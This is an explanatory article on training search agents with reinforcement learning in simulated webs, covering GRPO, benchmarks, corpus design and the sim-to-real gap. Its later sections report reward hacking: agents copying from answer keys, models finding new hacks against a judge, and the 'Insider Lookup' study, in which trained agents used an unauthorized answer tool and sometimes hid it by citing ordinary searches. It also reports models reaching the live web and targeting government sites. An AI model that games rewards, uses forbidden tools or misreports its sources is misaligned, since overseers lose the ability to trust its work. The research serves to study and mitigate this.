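# Training search agents with reinforcement learning in simulated web environments: reward design and shortcut exploitation

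## What is a search agent, and how does reinforcement learning train one?

A search agent is a language model that answers a question by running searches, reading the results and deciding whether to search again. An agent that handles long tasks, such as compiling a report from many sources, is usually called a deep research agent. Search agents grew out of retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program typically searches once, using the user's question as the query, and adds the results to the model's input. One search is often enough to find a simple fact, but not to answer a question that needs a second query based on the results of the first.

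Developers commonly train search agents by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a question, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this training uses a simulated web, which is a stored or artificial collection of pages used in place of the live internet. The score often depends only on the final answer, so an agent can score well with little or no research, and training then makes that behaviour more likely too.

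### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presented an early method for this kind of training and printed several complete attempts by its agent. In one, the agent has to find the city and state where the singer behind Curious, a women's fragrance, was born. This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it takes facts from several documents, each found using the one before. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test for browsing agents, distinguishes multi-hop questions from those whose answer must satisfy several independent clues, which an agent can look up in any order.

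The agent first reasons that it has to identify the singer. It then writes a query, "Curious fragrance information", between two markers that the surrounding software detects. The software pauses the model, runs the query and pastes an encyclopedia passage into the transcript. The passage names Britney Spears. The agent reasons again, queries her birthplace, and receives a passage that gives McComb, Mississippi. Although it now has the answer, it runs a third query about McComb before writing its final answer, "McComb, Mississippi", which is correct. Jin and colleagues describe the third search as the agent verifying its conclusion. It looks more like confusion, because the agent had just reasoned that it still had to find out which city and state McComb, Mississippi is. A comparison model trained on the same questions without a search tool mistook the singer for Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

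A complete attempt like this, from the first thought to the final answer, is called a rollout. In Search-R1, the search tool returns passages of text, so the agent never opens a page. Agents for the live web often have a separate tool for opening pages. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their agent a search tool that returns addresses with short descriptions, and a reading tool that takes an address and a question. A small language model reads the page and returns a brief answer, or a message that the page lacks the information. The rollout then repeats a cycle of thought, query, list of results and page. Rollouts vary widely in length. Search-R1 allowed four actions, enough for three searches and an answer, whereas Chen, Faria and colleagues report in *DR Tulu 2* that a single rollout of a deep research agent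 often takes hundreds of searches.

### What the training needs

Training requires a corpus, a retriever, a grader, and questions with reference answers. The corpus is the collection of documents the agent can search, and the retriever is the program that picks documents from it for each query. Jin and colleagues took their questions from two public datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. Their corpus was a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and their retriever, a model named E5, returned its three top-ranked passages.

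The grader is whatever turns an answer into a reward. It can be a string comparison, a language model acting as judge (a model judge), or a rubric, meaning a list of criteria against which someone or something scores a long answer. Search-R1 used the simplest option, an exact match between the agent's answer and the reference:

$$r = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the answer equals the reference}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

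This is an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A step reward is given for an action along the way, such as retrieving a useful document. Jin and colleagues used no step rewards and gave the agent no sample searches to imitate. *ReSearch* (2025), from the same month, also trained an agent to search without worked examples of the reasoning.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, Search-R1 averaged 43.1% exact matches across seven question sets, compared with 30.4% for retrieval-augmented generation using the same corpus and retriever. The agent also searched more often as training went on because searching produced answers that matched, although the reward did not include searching itself. In a follow-up, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained an agent with a search engine that returned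 random noise, and the agent stopped searching altogether.

An outcome reward also doesn't distinguish lucky guesses from well-researched answers. In one of the failed Search-R1 rollouts, the agent had to name the award for which a book that grew out of the magazine article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" was a finalist. It searched repeatedly, found only descriptions of the article, and answered "National Magazine Award" without evidence. The reference answer was the Pulitzer Prize, so the reward was zero. If the agent had guessed "Pulitzer Prize" on the same evidence, it would have received the reward for a correct answer.

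### Group relative policy optimization

A single 0 or 1 at the end of a rollout has to become a change in the probability of everything the agent wrote. The prevalent method for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. The current model produces $N$ rollouts of the same question, and the grader gives each a reward $r_i$. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation:

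$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}$$

The result $A_i$ is the rollout's advantage. The update raises the probability of the rollout's tokens (words or pieces of words) if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose one of five rollouts is correct. The mean is 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the correct rollout gets an advantage of 2 and each of the others gets −0.5. If all five succeed or all five fail, no rollout differs from the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason to choose questions of suitable difficulty, which Wan and colleagues do by checking before training how often the model solves them.

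Two properties of this calculation affect what an agent learns. First, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so the needless third query in the fragrance example would gain as much credit as the two useful ones. Second, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the advantage depends only on how an answer compares with the other answers to the same prompt. When a reward can be partial, as with a rubric, a poor answer therefore gains probability whenever the rest of the group is worse.

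The full objective, in the form suited to search, is

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\sum_t m_{i,t}}\sum_{t} m_{i,t}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

Here $t$ indexes the tokens of rollout $i$. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is token $t$'s probability under the current model divided by its probability under the version that generated the rollout. $m$ is a mask, $\epsilon$ is the clipping range, and $\beta D$ is a penalty.

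A search rollout includes retrieved passages, which the agent did not write. Without a correction, a successful rollout would push the model to reproduce those passages, even though its contribution was the query that retrieved them. Jin and colleagues therefore set the mask $m$ to 1 for the agent's own tokens and 0 for retrieved ones. The model still reads the retrieved tokens, but they are excluded from the update. The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.431 with the mask and 0.343 without it, while a 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 0.303 with it and 0.262 without.

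Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model, since a handful of rollouts provides little evidence. The ratio $\rho$ starts at 1 and moves away from it when the trainer makes several updates from the same batch. Search-R1 sets $\epsilon$ to 0.2, so a token in a successful rollout stops adding to the objective once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token in a failed rollout stops once its probability has fallen by 20%.

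**The penalty.** Small steps can still add up over hundreds of updates. The term $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it token by token as

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The expression is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The weight $\beta$ sets how much drift costs. It was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath and only 0.001 in Search-R1, and some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) on mathematics with tools, drops the penalty entirely. A light penalty leaves the model freer to learn new habits, whether or not they are habits its developers want.

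The main Search-R1 results come from proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model to predict the reward instead of comparing rollouts within a group, as GRPO does. GRPO learned faster in those experiments, but its reward collapsed in long runs. Starting from a raw 7-billion-parameter model, GRPO averaged 0.350 and PPO averaged 0.431. Starting from a version already tuned to follow instructions, GRPO came out slightly ahead, 0.396 to 0.385. Wan and colleagues got better results from RLOO, a relative of GRPO that, like the other two methods, reinforces whatever the grader rewards.

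### The tests behind the scores

Researchers report progress mostly on two groups of tests. The older group contains questions that an agent can largely answer from Wikipedia. One search often suffices for Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, while HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA, MuSiQue and Bamboogle are multi-hop sets. The newer group includes BrowseComp, which is much harder. *FALCA* (2026) describes it as 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but difficult to find, because the question's wording rarely matches the page that holds the answer. People wrote the questions, and *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) reports that the benchmark's creators confirmed that ChatGPT, with and without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them.

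The gap between the two groups is wide. When Wan and colleagues tested the Search-R1 agent on the live web, with a model grading the answers, it scored 79.2% on Natural Questions and 0.6% on a sample of 125 BrowseComp questions. Small agents have since improved a great deal. *Glasseek* (2026) reports 54.5% on BrowseComp for a 9-billion-parameter agent, or 61.6% if the agent may restart when it runs out of turns without answering. Among large commercial models, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announcement in July reported 90.4% for the company's Sol model and 92.2% with several agents running in parallel.

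Scores on the live web are hard to reproduce because search services change and reveal little about how they work. Chen, Ma and colleagues therefore made *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed corpus. It has 830 of the original questions and 100,195 documents, according to *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026), and a model grades the answers.

### Reward hacking and shortcuts

In reinforcement learning, reward hacking is behaviour that raises the reward without achieving what the designers wanted the reward to measure. One form of it is learning a shortcut, which for a search agent is a way of earning reward without doing the research the task's designers meant to require. The term "reward hacking" doesn't imply intent, because the training update raises the probability of any behaviour that scored well.

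Sometimes an agent reaches the correct answer in the wrong way. The mildest example is recall from memory. The comparison model that Jin and colleagues trained without a search tool still averaged 0.276, while a model of the same size with neither search nor this training averaged 0.181. Exact match rewards a remembered fact as much as a researched one. Whether recall counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose of the task. The Search-R1 instructions told the agent to search only if it lacked some knowledge, so recall was within the rules. But recall defeats the purpose if the developer wants an agent that can research things it has never read about. A leak is a clearer case. It occurs when the agent can read the answer, or material that gives it away, somewhere the developer did not intend, such as an answer key that happens to be in the corpus.

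In other cases, the grader rewards an answer that is wrong or has no support in the sources. Many developers have replaced exact match with looser graders because exact match can reject correct answers. When asked for the title of Weezer's debut album, the Search-R1 agent found the right page and correctly answered "Weezer", but it earned no reward because the reference answer was the album's nickname, "The Blue Album". A common substitute is the F1 score, which measures how many words the answer and the reference share. Wan and colleagues point out that it can give high marks to false answers. For the fragrance question, "Jackson, Mississippi" names the wrong city but would earn half the full reward because it shares one of two words with the reference.

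A better grader would stop rewarding the answer "Jackson," but it would still reward a correct answer that the agent remembered or copied from an answer key. To catch these cases, a developer has to examine the rollout or the corpus.

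## How is a simulated web built, and does training in one work?

Developers cannot inspect the index behind a live search service, and it can change from one day to the next. In a simulated web, the developer owns the pages and the retriever, and can delete a page that gives away an answer or rerun a suspicious query against the same documents. However, the reasons developers usually give for leaving the live web are cost, speed and, since autumn 2026, safety.

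### Why developers leave the live web

Search services charge for queries, and reinforcement learning uses many because every question takes a group of rollouts. In an example from *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), one pass over 30,000 questions, with eight rollouts per question and three searches per rollout, takes 720,000 queries and costs more than $500. Deep research agents need many more queries. *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, a December 2026 announcement by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), reports that a single training run can generate roughly 10 million queries, and that search fees for the institute's original DR Tulu agent came to around $5,000 per run. Developers pay these fees again for every run, and finding good training settings takes many runs.

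Services also cap how many queries a customer can send per second. Ai2 assumes a cap of 300 when it projects the speed of live training. At that rate, 10 million queries take more than nine hours, no matter how many processors the developer has.

A live search service may also rank pages differently from one week to the next, or fail to respond. Because GRPO compares rollouts of the same question, a timeout in one rollout changes the advantages of all the others, so the update partly reflects the service's reliability. A local corpus avoids this because the same query returns the same pages.

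Safety became a reason to simulate the web in October 2026, when OpenAI cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models. The company announced this on 23 October in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Built a Giant Fake Internet for Its Agents* that OpenAI built a large internet-like environment from indexed and cached web content. Models can search and browse it, use web apps and communicate with one another, but they can't visit arbitrary addresses. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, traces the decision to several security incidents. After one on 20 September, in which a model reached the live web, OpenAI suspended its main training work for almost two weeks. The company plans to keep the restriction until it has stronger security measures. It still maintains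 some outside connections that it needs to run and monitor experiments.

Earlier that month, Anthropic had taken the narrower step of suspending live internet access for its internal evaluations, which test models rather than train them. The suspension followed dangerous behaviour by the company's models, including targeting government websites, according to KFBK News Radio's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

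Pearl points out that a model trained offline practises in an environment very different from the one in which people will use it. How serious this drawback is depends on what the developer uses in place of the live web.

### A snapshot of Wikipedia

The simplest simulated web is a copy of Wikipedia. The developer downloads the articles, cuts them into passages, indexes the passages for the retriever and takes questions from public datasets. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 this way, using a copy from 2018. Searches are free, and other researchers can repeat the experiment on the same pages.

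The questions and the corpus come from different sources, so they may not match. Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of mismatch: the corpus may be out of date, a question may be ambiguous, or the reference answer may contradict the page that should support it. Any of these can corrupt the reward. For example, a question might ask who manages a football club when the reference answer names the current manager but the stored page names the previous one. In four rollouts, the model finds the page, gives the previous manager's name and receives a reward of 0. In a fifth, it guesses the current manager without searching and receives 1. Under GRPO, the guess gets an advantage of 2 and each of the other rollouts gets −0.5, so the model becomes more likely to guess and less likely to rely on the page.

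To show that this happens in practice, Zhang and colleagues compare two training curves. The reward rises steadily in their own environment, but in Search-R1's public training logs it swings widely and collapses after about 160 steps, which they blame on the data. The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, because the two runs use different questions and graders, and Jin and colleagues had already seen GRPO's reward collapse in long runs while PPO stayed stable on the same data. Mismatched questions can certainly cause training to reward the wrong rollout, but measuring the harm would require a run that corrected those questions and changed nothing else.

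Another drawback of Wikipedia is that language models have already been trained on most of it before their search training begins. An agent can therefore earn many rewards by answering from memory, and the developer cannot easily tell which ones.

### A language model that plays the search engine

In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the corpus with a second language model, which wrote the documents that a search engine might have returned for the agent's query. They first fine-tuned this model on records of real searches so that it could write either useful or noisy documents on request. During the agent's training, they gradually raised the share of noisy documents, which forced the agent to cope with worsening results.

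This arrangement removes search fees, although the second model needs its own processors. There is also no fixed set of facts, so two queries about the same person can return contradictory documents, and the developer has no stored page to check them against. Sun and colleagues put the agent's question and the reference answer into the second model's prompt to help it write about subjects it knows little about. A careless query may therefore return a document containing the answer, in which case the agent learns less about what makes a good query.

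Zhang and colleagues think ZeroSearch is often insufficient for long, multi-step tasks. A chain of searches works only if the documents found at different steps agree with each other, and nothing in ZeroSearch ensures that.

### An invented world

SearchGym also relies on text written by a model, but Zhang and colleagues fix the facts before the model writes any pages. They begin with a schema that lists the types of entity in the simulated world, such as countries, cities and people, and the attributes each type may have. Some attributes are plain values, such as a birth year, and others are links to another entity. The schema constrains these links, so a person has exactly one spouse and a city lies in exactly one country. A program then fills the schema with about 3,600 fictional but plausible entities. These entities and the labelled links between them form a knowledge graph.

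Next, a language model writes a Wikipedia-style page for each entity, based on the entity's attributes and its neighbours in the graph. Each page gets its own address and a randomly chosen layout, to imitate the variety of real websites. The agent has one tool that returns short excerpts with addresses and another that opens a page.

The graph may contain links that no reasonable search would uncover. A question that depended on such a link would punish good research, so Zhang and colleagues test every link. For a link from entity $u$ to entity $v$ they generate a set $Q_{uv}$ of 15 queries and run them all. They keep the link only if at least 5 of the queries retrieve $d_v$, the page about $v$:

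$$\text{keep } (u,v) \iff \big|\{\,q \in Q_{uv} : d_v \in \text{Top-}K(q)\,\}\big| \ge 5$$

Here $\text{Top-}K(q)$ is the set of $K$ pages that the retriever ranks highest for query $q$. For example, a link from an invented engineer to the invented town where she was born is dropped if only four of the 15 queries bring up the town's page.

The questions come from paths through the remaining links. Each path is one to 12 links long and never visits the same entity twice. The 31,648 simple questions each follow one path. Another 6,802 combine two independent paths, for instance to ask which of two people is older. In the other 2,622, the answer to one part is used in the next. Each of these roughly 41,000 questions has a reference answer taken from the same graph as the pages, so the football manager problem cannot arise.

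Training starts with simple questions of up to six links, then moves on to the compound and longer ones. Zhang and colleagues tested the agent on 103 text-only questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. It scored 28.2% after the first stage alone and 42.7% after both. Removing the page-opening tool, so that every search returned full pages, lowered the score to 35.9%.

One familiar weakness remains, because the reward is the F1 score. Clean questions do not repair a loose grader.

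An invented world makes recall harder because no model has read about its inhabitants before training. Zhang and colleagues held back 642 questions as a test. Without SearchGym training, Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters, answered 17.6% of the simple questions and 3.3% of the complex ones. With the training, it answered 75.0% and 40.6%. Part of that gain could come from memory, because the test questions concern the same 3,600 entities as the training questions, and the agent went through the training set up to five times. Questions about the real world are a better check because knowing the invented facts doesn't help answer them.

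Zhang and colleagues ran that check on the seven question sets from the Search-R1 experiments, with 2018 Wikipedia as the corpus. A model judge graded the answers, so the percentages are higher than exact-match scores for the same agents. Each row below gives one starting model's average after training in three kinds of environment. "Raw" models have had no instruction tuning.

| Starting model | Wikipedia snapshot (Search-R1) | Model as search engine (ZeroSearch) | Invented world (SearchGym) |
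|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, raw | 32.9 | 32.7 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 35.7 | 31.7 | 49.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 30.5 | 31.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | 52.6 with PPO, 39.7 with GRPO | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 39.7 with PPO, 42.9 with GRPO | 38.1 | 46.5 |

SearchGym leads in every row, but its instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, in the last row, did oddly poorly. It finished 12 points behind the raw model of the same size and 3 points behind an instruction-tuned model less than half its size, although all three trained in the same invented world. It also finished behind the raw model that Jin and colleagues trained on Wikipedia with PPO, so clean data evidently doesn't guarantee a good agent.

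The table also overstates the benefit of the environment itself, because SearchGym agents, unlike Search-R1 agents, had a tool for opening pages. They also had more turns and were trained with different software. The agent ASearcher (Gao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) is a closer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues largely copied its training settings. A version of ASearcher trained on a local Wikipedia copy averaged 56.6, only 2 points below SearchGym's best 7-billion-parameter agent.

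Training in the invented world seems to teach models to chain searches. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Qwen3-8B scored 31.3% with ordinary retrieval-augmented generation and 78.5% after SearchGym training. On Natural Questions, where one search is usually enough, it scored 54.5% before and 53.3% after. This fits the training questions, many of which require long chains. Zhang and colleagues also found that raising the longest chain from six links to 12 substantially improved results on hard research questions, while raising it only to nine helped little.

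### Real pages harvested in advance

For DR-Anything, the system behind DR Tulu 2, Chen and colleagues used real pages collected before training. They derived the questions from these documents, which avoids the mismatch in the Wikipedia method.

The developer supplies a document collection and a set of seeds, which can be names, facts or documents that users have clicked on. As few as 100 seeds are enough. A deep research agent starts from each seed, explores the collection and gathers what Chen and colleagues call privileged information, which it has seen but the agent in training will have to find. It then uses this information to write a question and a verifier, which contains the criteria for grading an answer.

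A corpus that held only the supporting documents would be too easy to search, because almost any query would turn up something useful. DR-Anything simulates the queries an agent would probably issue while working on the question, runs them once on the live web, and adds the resulting pages to the corpus. Some of these pages help and others only look relevant, so the agent has to learn to tell them apart, as it would on the live web. After that, the agent searches only this local corpus. One risk of this method is that a collected page may state the answer outright, and another is that a model may write questions that need no research.

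Chen and colleagues built three environments in this way, for general web search, company filings and scientific literature. Search fees came to $17.52, all for web searches made while building the environments, compared with $4,548 for training on the live web. These amounts cover only search fees, not the cost of running the agent that writes the questions or the processors that serve the local index. A rollout spent an average of 0.8 seconds waiting for search results, compared with 186 seconds on the live web.

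Cheaper searches also made longer rollouts practical. Ai2 reports that a training rollout for DR Tulu 2 could include up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens. Earlier open deep research agents were limited to at most half as many tokens, and some had to finish within 10 calls, which left them little chance to learn to recover from a bad line of inquiry.

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, using reinforcement learning alone, without first training it to imitate a stronger model. The trained agent averaged 49.3 across ten benchmarks. The best earlier open agent averaged 39.6, and Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost 100 times as large, was only 0.9 points ahead. On BrowseComp, the trained agent scored 44.6%, about 10 points below Glasseek, which has more than twice as many parameters. Training in the science and finance environments, one after the other,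 kept raising the agent's average, including on benchmarks outside those fields. This suggests the agent was learning research habits as well as subject matter.

### The sim-to-real gap

An agent that does well in a simulated web may do worse on the live web, a drop called the sim-to-real gap. A developer can measure it by training one agent in simulation and another on the live web, then testing both on the live web. If the agent trained in simulation does worse, its training missed something that the live web would have taught it.

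Chen and colleagues cite an earlier finding of such a gap by Wan and colleagues, and add that agents trained on Wikipedia or on general collections of web pages often do worse than agents trained with live search. Tests of the two versions of ASearcher gave mixed evidence. When Zhang and colleagues tested them with a live search service, the version trained on local Wikipedia solved 26.2% of the GAIA questions and the version trained on the web solved 38.8%. On xbench-DeepSearch, another set of hard research questions, the local version did better, solving 43% compared with 32% for the web version. In both tests, a question counted as solved if any of four attempts succeeded.

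The SearchGym agent scored 42.7% on GAIA and 49% on xbench-DeepSearch, ahead of the web-trained ASearcher on both. Zhang and colleagues take this as proof that skills learned in the invented world carry over to the real one. The lead on GAIA is only four of 103 questions, though the lead on xbench-DeepSearch is larger. The SearchGym agent averaged 3.7 searches and 0.9 opened pages per question, while ASearcher averaged 5.9 searches and almost never opened a page. The result shows that training in an invented world can produce a capable live searcher, but it doesn't isolate the effect of leaving the live web, because the two agents trained on different questions as well as different corpora.

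DR Tulu 2 allows a more direct comparison. Across the three environments, the model answered 27.5% of questions correctly on the live web before training, 35.4% after training on the live web, and 38.2% after training in simulation. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that they observed no sim-to-real gap. The 2.8-point lead is too small to show that simulation is better in general, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents need the live web to learn.

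The most likely reason for the difference from earlier work is the choice of pages. In one experiment, Chen and colleagues kept the training questions the same and changed only the corpus. The agent did better with pages collected around the questions than with a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia. An agent trained to search Wikipedia gets no reward for a good query when Wikipedia lacks the information, and it never sees the commercial pages, forum threads and near-duplicates that fill real search results.

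Some of the apparent sim-to-real gap may have had little to do with simulation. The Search-R1 agent answered almost no BrowseComp questions when Wan and colleagues tested it on the live web. It had trained on a Wikipedia snapshot, but also on fairly easy questions, with at most three searches per rollout and no tool for opening pages. An agent trained on the live web with the same limits would probably have struggled with BrowseComp too. DR Tulu 2 differs from Search-R1 in all these respects and started from a newer model.

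The result is also limited to a small model, which Chen and colleagues trained to search for information and read what it found. OpenAI's offline environment has to prepare much larger models that also use web apps, and a cached page is a poor substitute for a site that responds to a visitor's actions. Stored pages also go out of date, so a developer who wants agents to handle recent events has to collect new ones.

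The choice of retriever also affects what the agent learns. Chen and colleagues found that an agent trained with a weaker retriever searched more persistently and was more accurate on the live web than one trained with a stronger dense retriever, which matches queries to pages by meaning rather than by shared words. Outcome rewards may explain this unexpected result. If the retriever finds the right page even for a clumsy query, a rollout with a single clumsy query earns full reward, and the agent has no reason to learn to rephrase. With a weaker retriever, more of the successful rollouts include repeated search attempts.

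This effect must have a limit, because the agent that Jin, Yoon and colleagues trained with a search engine returning random noise stopped searching altogether. Persistence grows only if repeated searching works often enough for some rollouts in a group to succeed. SearchGym's filter keeps training within that limit by removing links that hardly any query can find, while accepting links on which two out of three queries fail.

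## Why does training favour shortcuts, and do the habits carry over to other tasks?

Training favours whatever the high-scoring rollouts have in common. An agent trained with a weak retriever learns to keep searching this way, and an agent can also learn a shortcut that scores well without research.

### One group of eight rollouts

Suppose an agent attempts the same question eight times, and the grader gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. In two rollouts, the agent comes across a page with the answer key and copies the answer. In the other six it does the research, which succeeds once. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so the GRPO advantages are

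$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.375}{0.484} \approx 1.29, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.375}{0.484} \approx -0.77$$

| What the agent did | Rollouts | Reward | Advantage of each | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied from the answer key | 2 | 1 | +1.29 | +2.58 |
| Researched and succeeded | 1 | 1 | +1.29 | +1.29 |
| Researched and failed | 5 | 0 | −0.77 | −3.87 |

The researched answer and the copied answers have the same advantage because the formula uses only each rollout's reward. But research fails more often, so its six rollouts average −0.43, while the shortcut averages +1.29. The update therefore makes the agent less likely to research questions of this kind. It also lowers the probability of any sensible queries in the five failed attempts.

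Training can favour shortcuts even more when they take fewer tokens than real research. The usual GRPO objective divides each rollout's contribution by the number of tokens the agent wrote. If copying takes 200 tokens and research takes 2,000, each token in the copying rollout gets ten times the weight of a token in the successful research rollout.

### How a rare habit spreads

A simple selection model shows how this adds up over many groups. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a measurement. Suppose the shortcut succeeds 95% of the time and research 30% of the time, and each round of training multiplies the odds of choosing the shortcut by $e^{0.95-0.30} = e^{0.65}$, or about 1.9. If $p_k$ is the share of rollouts that use the shortcut after $k$ rounds, then

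$$\frac{p_k}{1-p_k} = \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\,e^{0.65k}$$

A habit that starts in 1% of rollouts has odds of 1 to 99. It reaches half of all rollouts after about seven rounds, when $e^{0.65k} = 99$.

| Round | Rollouts using the shortcut | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.34 |
| 7 | 49% | 0.62 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.87 |
| 14 | 99% | 0.94 |

A developer who watches only the average reward would think the training was going very well, even though the agent's research had not improved. The habit is also hard to reverse by continuing the same training, because once almost every rollout in a group succeeds by the shortcut, the rewards are nearly equal and do little to push the agent back towards research.

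The weakest assumption here is that the odds grow by the same factor every round. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived an equation for GRPO in which rare behaviour grows much more slowly. They worked it out for correct and incorrect answers, but the algebra also fits a choice between a shortcut and research:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2\,\big(f_{\text{shortcut}} - f_{\text{research}}\big)$$

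Here $p$ is the shortcut's share of rollouts, $\eta$ sets the speed of learning, and each $f$ is the average advantage of rollouts of that kind. The second factor of $p(1-p)$, which the simple model lacks, appears because the trainer can reinforce a habit only in rollouts that contain it. If 1% of rollouts use the shortcut, a group of eight includes it on only about one question in 13.

With the same success rates, and with the two models set to the same speed at the halfway point, the equation predicts that the habit takes about 40 rounds to grow from 1% to 50%, instead of seven. It stays below 10% for roughly 35 of those rounds. A developer who reads a sample of rollouts early in a run might therefore find almost no shortcuts and still end up with an agent that relies on them.

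### When the shortcut wins

Training can favour a shortcut only if the shortcut is reachable and the agent tries it. In the equation, behaviour with a starting share of zero stays at zero, and Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training cannot create a way of working that the model never samples. This protects less than it seems to, because long training runs sample so much that even rare behaviour appears. A trick with a one in 10,000 chance of appearing in each rollout will turn up about ten times in 100,000 rollouts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes something similar in software-engineering and terminal tasks. Its developers used a model judge to catch reward hacking and had to update the judge's criteria during the run as the model found new hacks.

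The shortcut also spreads only if it earns more reward than research. If research succeeded 60% of the time instead of 30%, the habit would take 13 rounds rather than seven to grow from 1% to 50% in the simple model. If research succeeded more than 95% of the time, the habit would shrink.

Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems and deliberately corrupted its rewards. Accuracy rose when correct programs earned rewards more often than incorrect ones, and fell when the reverse was true. Their analysis predicts that wrong rewards only slow learning as long as correct programs are rewarded more often, so a grader doesn't have to be perfect. But they added errors at random, whereas a shortcut exploits errors that follow a pattern. A grader that wrongly accepts only 5% of bad answers overall may still accept nearly all the bad answers of one particular kind, and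 the agent will drift towards giving those answers.

A search agent may settle on a shortcut before its research has had time to improve. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of training for reasoning, separates two effects of reinforcement learning. The model first settles on one of the strategies it already has, which took about 40 training steps, and then gets better at that strategy over a much longer period. If search agents learn in the same order, they could adopt a shortcut while they are still poor at research. They would then produce few research rollouts to learn from, which would make it harder to outgrow the shortcut.

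### Measuring the pressure in real runs

Biologists describe this kind of change with the Price equation, which splits the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The trait is $z$ and the fitness is $w$, which here depends on reward. The first term is selection, which makes a trait more common if its carriers do well. The second is transmission, the change in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next.

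*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to features inside a language model during GRPO training on grade-school mathematics. Features that went along with high reward at the start of training became stronger and those that went along with low reward became weaker, though the size of the change varied. The equation's selection term is a covariance, so a trait can spread because it accompanies successful behaviour, whether or not it contributes to the success.

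Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework that quantifies the training pressures on a trait. Researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research developed the framework and verified it on several training pipelines and models. They want to identify the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can remove the cause. The selection model above includes only one pressure, the difference in success rates, and assumes its size. A developer with a real training run would have to measure that pressure and would probably find others, such as the effect of rollout length.

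### The Insider Lookup experiment

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, observed search agents come to rely on a shortcut under controlled conditions. They used the same seven question sets as Search-R1 and gave each agent an ordinary search tool. The list of tools also included an "Insider Lookup", which returned the correct answer. This tool was documented as reserved for analysts and internal review staff, and as unauthorized in the public search workspace, where the agent was working.

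The reward was exact match on the final answer, as in Search-R1. Each answer also had to cite one to three documents in a source statement. This let Li and colleagues measure how often an agent used the lookup, and how often it did so while presenting the answer as the result of ordinary search. They call the second "undisclosed use". Neither measurement affected the reward.

They trained three small models with GRPO and then tried to undo the damage with a remedy of their own.

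| Model | Stage | Used the lookup | Used it without disclosure | Correct without the lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | Before training | 0.2% | 0.1% | 15.8% |
| | Trained for correct answers | 99.7% | 14.6% | 0.0% |
| | After the remedy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 0.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% |
| | Trained for correct answers | 99.9% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| | After the remedy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.8% |
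| Qwen3-8B | Before training | 0.1% | 0.0% | 33.2% |
| | Trained for correct answers | 100.0% | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| | After the remedy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 47.4% |

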